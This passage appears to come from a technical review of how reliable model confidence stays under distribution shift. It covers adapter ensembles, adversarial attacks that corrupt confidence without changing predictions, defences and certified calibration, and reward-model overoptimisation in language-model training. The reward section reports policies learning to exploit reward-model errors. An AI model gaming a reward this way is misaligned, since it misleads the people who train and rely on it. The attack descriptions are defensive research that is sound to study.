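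Averaging the predictions of five fine-tuned adapters usually improved both accuracy and ECE across six sets of multiple-choice questions, but the results depended heavily on the task. On CommonsenseQA, with 8,741 training questions, the ensemble had an accuracy of 83% and an ECE of 0.06. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, with 411 training questions, its accuracy was 41% and its ECE 0.40, which implies a mean confidence of roughly 0.8. The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions. Five adapters that have all overfitted the same 411 questions can share their overconfidence, which averaging can't remove. A strong penalty on large values in the adapters' B matrices was more effective than averaging at preventing extreme confidence on the small datasets, and combining the two gave the best NLL.

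To test under shift, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned adapters on CommonsenseQA and tested them on MMLU, or fine-tuned them on some MMLU subjects and tested them on others. Ensembles had lower ECE and NLL than single adapters, but they didn't stop the model from losing knowledge of MMLU subjects while it learned CommonsenseQA.

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, found a smaller benefit from an ensemble of five LoRA adapters on Mistral-7b. Averaging clearly reduced the effects of overfitting on CommonsenseQA, but the ensemble did not differ significantly from its members on the two MMLU subject groups. They attribute this to the small MMLU training sets.

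They also tested whether disagreement identified unfamiliar questions. After fine-tuning on MMLU's science and mathematics questions, the ensemble's members disagreed more about new questions of that kind than about social science or everyday reasoning, whereas an operator would want more disagreement on the unfamiliar subjects. Disagreement in this test seems to have depended on how difficult the questions were, not how unfamiliar. In another test, an ensemble trained for too long on CommonsenseQA became more certain about social science questions, including ones it got wrong.

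The number of trainable weights alone doesn't explain the adapter ensemble's advantage. On CIFAR-100, Mühlematter and colleagues compared an ensemble of 16 small adapters, with 10.7 million trainable weights in total, to one large adapter with 9.5 million. The large adapter had an accuracy of 77.0% and an ECE of 0.080, worse on both measures than the ensemble and also worse than a single small adapter. This doesn't contradict Abe and colleagues, who claim only that a well-chosen single network can match an ensemble, because the large adapter was evidently a poor choice.

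### Rivals from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use ensembles as a baseline for methods that need less compute. Many of these methods are Bayesian, meaning they learn a range of plausible values for the adapter's weights instead of one value, and average predictions over that range.

*C-LoRA* (2025) fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested them on chemistry and physics to represent a large shift. Deep ensembles were generally more accurate than C-LoRA, a method that adapts its uncertainty to each question and that scored only 31% on physics. C-LoRA had clearly lower ECE and NLL, however, so a developer would have to choose between more accurate answers and better-calibrated confidence.

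*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports matching or beating ensembles under shift with a fraction of the compute. Its method had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on computer science, law and health questions, at 11.1%, 16.5% and 12.9%. A simpler method, which estimates the range of weights only after training, did better on familiar data and small shifts but worse on most large ones. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) also claims better calibration under shift than its baselines, which include ensembles of saved states from a single training run. Its method needs no more than one training run.

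Each of these papers proposes its own method, so the ensembles may not have been set up as well as they could be. Still, the papers all indicate that averaging a few adapters is no longer the obvious choice for a fine-tuned language model under a large shift.

### What an ensemble costs

Sharing weights saves far more storage than computation. Mühlematter and colleagues measured both kinds of 16-member ensemble on one graphics processor, using vision transformers with 87 million weights each:

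| | Separate networks | Shared network with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,392 million | 97 million |
| Memory for predictions | 21.6 GiB | 2.3 GiB |
| Time to classify one image | 83 ms | 15 ms |
| Time for one pass through the training data | 1,824 s | 1,832 s |

The shared version classifies single images faster partly because it runs its members together, while the separate networks ran one after another. Every member still processes every input, so the total arithmetic is about the same. For a language model, each answer takes roughly five times as much computation with five adapters as with one, although the adapters add little to the download size.

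Bayesian adapters don't necessarily take less compute than ensembles. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Mühlematter and colleagues found that their ensemble made predictions more than ten times faster than one Bayesian adapter method. The ensemble was also two percentage points more accurate, with nearly the same ECE (0.038, against 0.036 for the Bayesian method).

### Sampling one model, or combining several

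Measuring confidence by how often one model's repeated answers agree needs no extra training and works through a commercial interface that hides the output probabilities. But every answer comes from the same weights, so if those weights encode a false belief, all ten runs may give the same wrong answer with a confidence of 1.

For a multiple-choice question that the model answers directly, repeated sampling at its normal temperature only estimates the probabilities the model already has. Sampling can add information when the model first writes out its reasoning, because different lines of reasoning may lead to different answers. Estimates from few runs are also imprecise. If the true agreement rate is 80%, ten runs give a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and reducing that to 4 points takes a hundred runs.

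*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between answers in place of labels to calibrate a model's confidence. When the researchers calibrated on mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested on another, their method had an average ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for the model's token probabilities. The gain depended on how they estimated agreement. A variant that inferred it from token probabilities had low ECE on in-distribution data but did worse under shift than a variant that learned to predict agreement. When the shift was between sets of mathematics problems, it did worse than even the uncorrected token probabilities.

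Combining models from different developers seems more promising in principle, because their errors may have less in common than those of five adapters on one base model. In the earlier calculation, averaging removed most of the overconfidence when errors were independent and none when they were identical. Errors from real models fall between these extremes, since developers train on much of the same public text. This overlap may limit the benefit, as Abe and colleagues found that mixing different designs trained on the same images brought no extra robustness.

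Ensembles also have practical difficulties. The models must choose from a common set of answers, or someone has to decide which free-text answers mean the same thing. An operator pays to run every model on every question. The guarantee compares the ensemble only with its average member, so adding a weak model to a strong one can make predictions worse than those of the strong one alone.

### How much degradation remains

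On corrupted images, ensembles removed much of the calibration error, but in the 2019 comparison their ECE was still above 0.11 on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets. On satellite images under cloud, Lehmann and colleagues had more success replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, which roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. With an initial error near 0.40, halving it would still leave a gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

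Language models fine-tuned on a narrow task can degrade as badly. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) repeated the OpenBookQA experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and included C-LoRA, the method that had been better calibrated than ensembles in its own paper:

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 86.9% | 6.5% |
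| ARC, easy (small shift) | 85.5% | 5.6% |
| ARC, challenging (small shift) | 81.6% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry (large shift) | 45.6% | 26.5% |
| Physics (large shift) | 40.4% | 30.3% |

Small shifts hardly affected calibration. Large shifts raised ECE to more than four times its original value, and ECE on chemistry was about double the 12.5% reported in C-LoRA's own paper. If all the calibration error came from overconfidence, mean confidence fell from about 93% on familiar questions to 72% on chemistry and 71% on physics, roughly half as far as accuracy did. A user who relied on the model's confidence on physics would then expect about 71 correct answers in 100 and get 40.

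## Shifts chosen by an adversary or an optimiser

Fog and new hospital scanners make a model's confidence estimates less reliable by accident, but people also choose inputs that exploit a model's weak points. They word prompts to get past guard models, which classify prompts or responses as safe or harmful, and a loan applicant might tamper with a document that a bank's model reads. A training process can also produce inputs that exploit a model's weak points, without anyone intending it. Shifts produced by an adversary or a training process depend on the model under test, so no fixed list of changes can represent them.

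### Average loss and worst loss

A corruption benchmark averages a model's loss over a fixed list of changes. An adversarial test concerns the largest loss over a set S of permitted changes, such as all those that move no pixel by more than ε:

worst loss = E[ max over δ in S of loss(f(x + δ), y) ].

The loss can be a plain error or a score that depends on confidence, such as the Brier score. With enough test images, a tester can estimate the average loss to any desired precision. The worst loss is harder to estimate because S contains too many changes to try them all. The tester instead searches S and records the highest loss found, which can't exceed the worst loss but may be well below it. A high result therefore proves that the model is vulnerable, but a low result could mean either that the model is robust or that the search was weak.

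A network can cope well with random noise and still fail on a chosen change of the same size, so a good corruption score implies little about the worst case. Suppose each of an image's n values can rise or fall by ε, and the network's score for a class moves by wᵢ times the change in value i, where every wᵢ has the same size w. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about εw√n. An adversary who picks every sign to push the score the same way moves it by εwn, which is √n times as far. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. Real networks aren't linear, but many are close enough to linear over small changes for this calculation to be somewhat informative.

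Corruption and adversarial scores also cover different changes. Thick fog alters pixels by far more than most adversarial tests allow, so a corruption score is not even a lower bound on the worst loss when pixel changes are limited to a small size.

### Attacks that leave accuracy alone

In most adversarial tests, the attacker tries to change the predicted class, which lowers accuracy. An attacker can instead make only the confidence scores less reliable, without changing any predictions.

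Small changes to a model's confidence can make some measures of its uncertainty estimates much worse without changing its accuracy. On familiar data, the invented model from the first section gave a confidence of 0.95 to 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and 0.60 to 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones. If an attacker lowers the confidence by 0.05 on each right answer and raises it by 0.05 on each wrong one, accuracy stays at 81% and the Brier score rises only from 0.1245 to 0.1519. But AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.59, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. ECE rises so much because right and wrong answers that used to share a bin, where their errors cancelled, now fall into separate bins.

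Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, did this to real networks, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They ran one version of the attack with full access to the network, and another in which they could see only its predicted labels and worked out the changes on stand-in models. They measured damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, so a value of 69.9 means an average selective risk of about 7%.

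The table gives their results for one ResNet50 with 76.01% accuracy, at a limit of 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 of the usual 255 levels. The three reference values follow from the error rate e = 0.24. A random ranking gives an expected area of e. The worst ranking puts every wrong answer first, which gives e(1 + ln(1/e)), and the best puts every wrong answer last.

| Ranking by confidence | Area × 1,000 |
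|---|---|
| Best possible | 31 |
| No attack | 69.9 |
| Random order | 240 |
| Attack through stand-in models | 436.9 |
| Attack with full access | 555.4 |
| Worst possible | 582 |

After either attack, a user would do better to choose answers at random than by confidence. For another network, EfficientNetB0, nearly all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong under the full-access attack. Every predicted label stayed the same, so the damage could not be detected by measuring accuracy.

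The attack through stand-ins raised the ResNet50's Brier score from 0.336 to 0.652, while accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places. This is evidence against the objection that calibration measures mostly repeat accuracy, although the Brier score was almost a fixed function of accuracy for some ensembles on corrupted ImageNet images.

Systems built to abstain are also vulnerable. Galil and El-Yaniv trained SelectiveNet, a network that learns which inputs to reject, on CIFAR-10 and then attacked it. In one version of the network, the attack raised the error rate on the inputs it accepted from 0.67% to 8.29%.

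One weakness of the attack is that the attacker needs to know the right answers or have another model that predicts them well, but some aims don't require this. Someone who wants a lender to fail could raise the model's confidence in every approval, whether or not the applicant will repay. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite aim of making a medical system unsure about every patient, to flood the hospital with unnecessary checks.

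In the same experiments, one search failed to find the worst case. For a network that estimates confidence with dropout, the attack with full access raised the area to 624 at a limit of 0.005, but only to 445 at a limit of 0.05. The larger limit permits every change that the smaller one does, so its true worst case must be at least 624. A tester who had tried only the larger limit would have underestimated the danger.

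### Ensembles under attack

Averaging several networks reduced overconfidence on corrupted images, but a chosen change can still degrade an ensemble's confidence estimates. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks that was 77.61% accurate. At the 0.005 limit, attacks built with stand-ins of the same design raised the area from 63.8 to 279.1, and those built with stand-ins of other designs raised it to 182.1. A random order would score 224, so the ensemble's confidence was worse than random under the first attack and still slightly informative under the second.

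The ensemble did better than the single ResNet50, whose area reached 436.9 when the stand-ins shared its design. But much of the protection came from the attacker's poor choice of stand-ins. When the researchers used ResNet50 stand-ins to attack single networks of four other designs, the areas ended up between 185.1 and 236.9, and the lowest was almost the same as the ensemble's. A developer can't rely on attackers not knowing which design is in use, especially when the weights are public.

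When the attacker has full access, the benefit of an ensemble depends on how large a change the attacker can make. At a limit of 0.0005, an ensemble of ten had an area of 133.7, compared with 269 for the single network. At 0.005 the areas were 510.5 and 555.4, so using ten times the computation reduced the area by only about 8%.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested an ensemble that averages a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 images altered to lower the transformer's confidence without changing its predictions. In one version of the test, the ensemble's ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.091. In the other, it rose only to 0.048, but mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637. Accuracy can't differ from mean confidence by more than the ECE, so it must have dropped from at least 89% to between 59% and 69%. The attack preserved the transformer's predictions but changed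 many of the ensemble's. Most of this damage doesn't show in the ECE, just as the damage to the ResNet50 didn't show in its accuracy.

### What defences achieve

Obadinma and colleagues distinguish four aims an attacker might have. The results below are for a single ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The attacker saw only the model's outputs.

| Aim | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
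| No attack | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Raise confidence on every answer | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Lower confidence on every answer | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Give every answer a random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 |
| Lower it on right answers, raise it on wrong ones | 0.502 | 0.606 |

Raising confidence appears to do little harm by comparison because the network is so accurate. If every confidence is 1, ECE equals the error rate, about 0.12 here. On images where accuracy had fallen to 60%, the same attack could push ECE to 0.40, all of it from overconfidence. The table's large values come mostly from correct answers with low confidence, which waste a reviewer's time but don't let errors through.

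The last aim has a theoretical ceiling. With accuracy q and K classes, confidence can fall to just above 1/K on correct predictions without changing them, and rise to 1 on wrong ones. ECE is then q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K, or 0.99 for this network. The attack reached 0.606 because the researchers limited the number of steps.

They then compared defences against this last attack. In adversarial training, a model trains on inputs that an attack has altered, so that it learns to resist them. Compression scaling, their own method, moves low confidences up into a narrow high range after the model has made its prediction.

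| Defence (ResNet-50, CIFAR-100) | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling gave the best calibration before the attack and the worst after it. Compression scaling did best under attack, although its ECE of 0.218 was still four times what it had been before the attack. The method relies on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right, so low confidence is probably the work of an attacker. That assumption fails under an ordinary shift. If cloud over a satellite image has lowered accuracy to 50% and confidence has fallen to match, raising the confidence would bring back the overconfidence described in earlier sections. Obadinma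 and colleagues didn't report a test under ordinary shift, so anyone considering the method should run one.

The attack is also hard to detect. Three published detectors recognise ordinary adversarial images well, but on attacks that left the predicted labels unchanged, their AUROC often fell by more than 0.2, and in one case from 1.00 to 0.52, which is close to guessing.

Results on adversarial training seem to conflict. Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant gain from it. At a limit of 0.005 with full access, their adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one (569.9 compared with 553.3, where lower is better), but at a limit of 0.0005 it did much better (144.7 compared with 291.5). The training method they tested was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images, which may be why it offered so little protection.

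Ledda and colleagues looked at 23 networks that developers had trained specifically to withstand attacks, and argue that such training makes networks underconfident by nature. Take a task with two classes where the true probability of one class is z. Ordinary training, with unlimited data, leads the network to report z. If an attacker can shift the reported probability by β in either direction, the best value to report becomes

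α = z − β(2z − 1).

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, that is 0.74. An attack that adds 0.2 raises the confidence to 0.94, only a little above the truth. Ledda and colleagues offer the derivation only as a guide, because it covers two classes and assumes that training reaches a perfect balance between attacker and network.

The experiments broadly agree with it. Before any attack, seven of the eight ImageNet networks were underconfident, by 0.06 to 0.19. An attack that raised confidence, with a limit of 4/255, left four of the eight overconfident by 0.12 to 0.28. The other four were underconfident by 0.01 to 0.07 after the attack. These were the larger, newer networks, with accuracies of 76% to 79% on ordinary images, compared with 53% to 64% for the rest. Of fifteen CIFAR-10 networks, five finished overconfident, none by more than 0.06. One network's results are unreliable because its design interferes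 with the attack's search method.

These figures are signed averages, so they would not show an attack that raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones, because the two effects cancel. Ledda and colleagues instead measure how far an attacker can move each prediction's uncertainty in both directions. The network with the widest range on CIFAR-10 ranked eighth of fifteen for accuracy under attack, so robust accuracy doesn't guarantee robust confidence. When an attacker tried to make images from unseen classes look familiar, the same network's AUROC for separating them from familiar images fell from 0.840 to 0.348, whereas for most of the other networks it fell from about 0.82 to about 0.65.

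In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), an attack with a limit of 2/255 raised the ECE of an ordinary ResNet50 on ImageNet from 0.037 to 0.472 without changing the predicted labels. After adversarial training, ECE started higher, at 0.090, but the most harmful attack raised it only to 0.135. Adversarial training thus seems to make calibration slightly worse on ordinary images but much less vulnerable to attack. An attack that raised confidence lowered this network's ECE to 0.009, because the network had been underconfident, so anyone monitoring only ECE would have mistaken the attack for an improvement.

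### Certified calibration

A search gives a lower bound on the worst case. Certification is meant to give an upper bound, by proving that no permitted change can do more than a stated amount of harm. Emde and colleagues build on two guarantees that other researchers developed for single predictions. Within a radius R around an image, the predicted class can't change, and the confidence must stay between l and u.

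Such guarantees come from a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the predictions. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. The noise masks small changes to the image, so the combined prediction can change only slowly as the image changes. Statistics on the copies give the interval, so the guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty.

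For the Brier score, the step from single predictions to a whole test set is easy. The worst case puts every right answer at the bottom of its interval and every wrong one at the top:

certified Brier score = (1/N) [ Σ over right answers (1 − lᵢ)² + Σ over wrong answers uᵢ² ].

In the invented example, with intervals of 0.05 on either side, this gives 0.1519, which is the Brier score after the attack. An operator with those certificates would therefore know that no permitted attack could make it worse.

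The worst-case ECE is harder to compute, because errors within a bin can cancel out. If right and wrong answers stay in one bin, moving all their confidences in the same direction raises ECE more than moving them in opposite directions. An exact answer requires finding the worst combination of bin assignments and confidences. Emde and colleagues use a numerical solver, which found larger errors than two simpler methods but may still miss the maximum. They therefore call the result an approximate certificate, which is not strictly a guarantee.

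For CIFAR-10, they took the networks with close to the highest certified accuracy at each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network provably classifies correctly under any attack within the radius. The calibration columns give the lowest approximate worst-case ECE among those networks, both for ordinary adversarial training and for the better of two new methods that train on attacks against calibration.

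| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, ordinary | Worst-case ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The radius is the total length of the change over all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Spread evenly, a radius of 0.5 moves each number by 0.5/√3072 = 0.009, or about 2.3 of 255 levels. Even at this small radius, the best available certificate can't rule out an ECE of about 0.41. An attacker may not be able to reach that value, because the true worst case lies somewhere between the highest ECE found by search and the certified upper bound. The calibration figures exclude every image whose predicted class could change within the radius. On ImageNet, the new training methods improved the results by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

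Current certificates for calibration are informative for very small changes but too loose to be of much use for larger ones. They also cover only changes of bounded size to numerical inputs, so they don't apply to reworded prompts.

### When training finds the errors

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, although researchers reported in 2025 that adversarial prompts lowered language models' stated confidence by up to 30%. Language models also face a version of this problem without an attacker. Developers often train them with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. It estimates the chance that someone prefers answer 2 to answer 1 as σ(r₂ − r₁), where r is the score and σ turns any number into a probability. The language model being trained, called the policy, then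 learns to produce high-scoring answers, including some that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them.

Picking the highest-scoring of several answers is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the highest score will be overrated by 1.77 on average. If five reward models with independent errors score each answer and the developer picks the answer with the highest mean score, the average overrating falls to 0.79. If the five models share all their errors, it stays at 1.77, and if half of each model's error variance comes from an error common to all five, it is 1.37.

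Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much real reward models differ. They pretrained a T5 language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on human judgements. This gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. On new comparisons like those in the training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, mean accuracy was 71.4% for summaries of online posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% for helpful replies (standard deviation 0.6 points).

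When used to choose the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Choosing the best of 16 changes the distribution of answers by at most ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, so a limited shift was enough to reveal the differences. Reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to score highly, made the reward models agree even less about how to rank the policy's answers, especially when training let the policy move far from its starting point.

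Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, but they tended to overrate the same answers, so an operator who took their agreement as evidence of a good answer would have been misled. Models from other pretraining runs gave those answers clearly lower scores, and the gap did not disappear as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and combined the scores in several ways. One method subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which penalises answers the members disagree about. If four members give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it −3, the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the final score is −1.4. If all five give it 1, there is no penalty, even if the answer deserves a lower score.

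Ensembles were harder to exploit than single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The researchers used larger models as judges, including a reward model trained on the same data. Because that model might share the small models' errors, they also used a language model that had not seen those data.

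Even the more varied ensembles failed where every member made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Using five random seeds can't correct an error that all five models learn from the same human judgements. Eisenstein and colleagues contrast this with a study by Coste and colleagues from the same year, which found that ensembles effectively mitigate the problem. That study used synthetic preference labels, whereas theirs used human labels and examined the failures individually.

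Pretraining several models from scratch is rarely affordable. The cheaper alternatives that Eisenstein and colleagues mention, including ensembles of small LoRA adapters, all start from one pretrained model, so they belong to the type that did less well here. The experiments used small models by current standards, and the size of the benefit may be different today. But at any scale, disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that every member shares. Finding such errors requires new human judgements of the trained policy's answers, because a reward model's accuracy on its original comparisons gives almost no information about them.

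## Language models on changed questions, domains and wordings

Ordinary use also exposes a language model to inputs that differ from those used to test its confidence, as when a user asks about a new subject, writes in another language or rephrases a request. Whether the confidence stays reliable depends partly on how an evaluator obtains it, because different methods can give different confidence values for the same answer.

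### Reading confidence from a language model

The most direct source is the output probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each. For a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can take the probabilities of the option letters, rescale them to add up to 1 and use the highest. For a longer response, the usual choice is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

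confidence = exp( (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given everything before it. The averaging stops long responses from getting tiny values, but it can bury the part that matters. If 100 routine tokens have a probability of 0.99 each and the one token that decides the answer has 0.5, the confidence comes out at 0.98.

An evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or count how often its repeated answers agree, as in the studies described earlier. A second model can be used to convert hedges in the response, such as "probably", into a confidence score. Researchers with access to the weights can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. Training a probe usually requires labelled examples.

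### A shift from what?

Researchers testing networks on ImageNet-C knew which photographs the networks had trained on. Developers of large language models rarely publish their training data, so an outsider can't tell whether a question about Roman law is unfamiliar to a model or appeared word for word in its training.

Researchers therefore choose a known reference point, such as the questions used to calibrate the confidence estimates, the problems in the last stage of training, or the original wording of an instruction. They can then specify whether the subject, language, difficulty or phrasing has changed. This change is a shift for the calibration procedure, but it may not be one for the model, whose training data could include a great deal about both the old subject and the new one.

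### Accuracy and confidence in 80 models

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. They measured confidence from token probabilities, a number the model stated and its hedging words, all taken from the same response, so differences between the three measures can't come from different answers.

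They conclude that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better uncertainty estimates. Their main example is a poor one, because the text gives a large Qwen3 model an accuracy of 67% while the full results list 88.0%. Other models in the results support the claim better:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probabilities | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.748 |
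| Grok-3-beta | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.790 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91.5% | 0.075 | 0.219 | 0.578 |

GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-beta are almost equally accurate, but their stated confidence differs a lot in quality. With token probabilities the order reverses, so it makes little sense to call either model "well calibrated" without naming the method. Phi-4-reasoning is far more accurate than both, yet its stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. (Its accuracy may be flattering. Tao and colleagues dropped responses in the wrong format, 17% on average across models, and reasoning models often ran out of space before answering.)

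Tao and colleagues also report that larger models and models with step-by-step reasoning are better calibrated. Here the objection that ECE mostly restates accuracy has real force. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum when a model is overconfident at every level. For stated confidence in the Qwen3 family, the sum hardly moves:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
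|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.91 | 0.526 |
| 4 billion | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.90 | 0.691 |
| 8 billion | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.91 | 0.712 |
| 32 billion | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.93 | 0.689 |
| 8 billion, with reasoning | 84.0% | 0.073 | 0.91 | 0.764 |

All five models seem to state about 90% confidence on average, whether they answer a quarter or five sixths of the questions correctly. Calibration improved because accuracy rose while average confidence stayed about the same. If the models were equally confident on harder questions, calibration error would rise again. The increase in AUROC is a real improvement, though, because giving every answer the same confidence can't produce it.

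Hedging words gave the best results of the three, by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC averaged over all the models. Some of that advantage has little to do with uncertainty, because small models often ignored the required format and the judge gave those responses low confidence. Many of those responses were also wrong, which is why the 0.6-billion-parameter model got a higher AUROC from hedging (0.763) than the 32-billion-parameter one (0.705).

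In Tao and colleagues' tests, agreement between answers gave better uncertainty estimates than single-response methods. With ten extra answers per question, the 32-billion-parameter model's ECE was 0.082 and its AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.149 and 0.705 for the best single-response method on each measure.

The AUROC from hedging words also varied by subject, and was over 10% higher on mathematics, biology, health and physics than on law, philosophy, history and psychology. A confidence threshold validated on science questions would probably let through more errors than expected on legal ones.

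### Calibrating on one set of questions and testing on another

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* contains a cleaner test of shift, because the researchers controlled which questions the correction came from. In place of a label for each calibration question, the researchers have the model answer twice and record 1 if the final answers match and 0 if they don't. One such pair is nearly worthless. But over many questions with a similar raw score U, the share of matches estimates the average agreement rate:

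E[match | U] = E[agreement rate | U].

The researchers then fit a non-decreasing step function that maps the raw score to the agreement rate. After deployment, the model answers once and the function converts its score into a confidence. The raw score can be the token probabilities or the output of a probe trained on the same kind of matches.

The tests covered nine open reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. The average ECEs below come from two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of general and science questions. "Same" means the calibration and test questions came from one set, and "other" means they came from different sets.

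| Confidence | Maths, same | Maths, other | Questions, same | Questions, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Probe (two answers per question), corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 extra answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

The top and bottom rows barely change because neither method is fitted to a calibration set. The loss in the middle rows therefore comes from applying a correction to a different set of problems from the one it was fitted on. On mathematics, correcting the token probabilities more than halved their ECE when the calibration and test problems came from the same set, but raised it by about 40% when they came from different sets. The probe lost less, but on new mathematics problems it was barely better than the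 uncorrected probabilities.

Under language shift, the probe had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for uncorrected token probabilities. This is good evidence that the probe still helps in new languages, but it doesn't show that changing the language made the token probabilities less calibrated, since nobody had fitted them to the old languages.

For the models as released, stated confidence was less well calibrated than token probabilities in all three kinds of test. Even with the best of ten prompts for eliciting it, its ECE was 0.175 in the language tests, 0.135 on mathematics and 0.398 on the other questions.

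### What training does to confidence

Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that larger language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Later work found that training models to produce answers people prefer, known as preference training, tended to make them overconfident. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still treats this overconfidence as the main calibration failure in such models, and cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among the evidence.

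The Qwen3 results are more mixed. Tao and colleagues tested six models before and after post-training, the stage that includes preference training. In all six, the ECE of stated confidence fell and the ECE of token probabilities rose, for example from 0.324 to 0.418 for token probabilities in the 4-billion-parameter model. The text of their paper nevertheless describes an improvement on all three methods. Accuracy rose in five of the six pairs, which would have lowered ECE if token probabilities had stayed the same. So post-training seems to have made token probabilities more overconfident and stated confidence somewhat more reliable.

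Reasoning models go through another kind of training, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model when it is correct. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects stated confidence. They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested them on new problems of that kind and on three unfamiliar sets: GPQA (198 expert-level science questions), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (short factual questions that the models nearly always got wrong).

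The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter model. "Before" refers to a version trained only to format its responses, so it isn't quite an unmodified model.

| Questions | Before: accuracy, ECE | Rewarded for right answers: accuracy, ECE | CALIBER: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (familiar) | 75.1%, 0.137 | 83.3%, 0.162 | 81.7%, 0.022 |
| GPQA | 54.0%, 0.248 | 59.9%, 0.400 | 58.0%, 0.025 |
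| TriviaQA | 52.6%, 0.298 | 57.4%, 0.418 | 57.0%, 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 3.6%, 0.887 | 5.1%, 0.942 | 4.9%, 0.399 |

Rewarding only correct answers, with no penalty for confident errors, raised both accuracy and ECE on every set, so the extra calibration error can't be a by-product of lost accuracy. Accuracy and ECE then added up to more than 0.99 on every set because the model, in effect, stated nearly 100% confidence for every answer. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53, close to chance.

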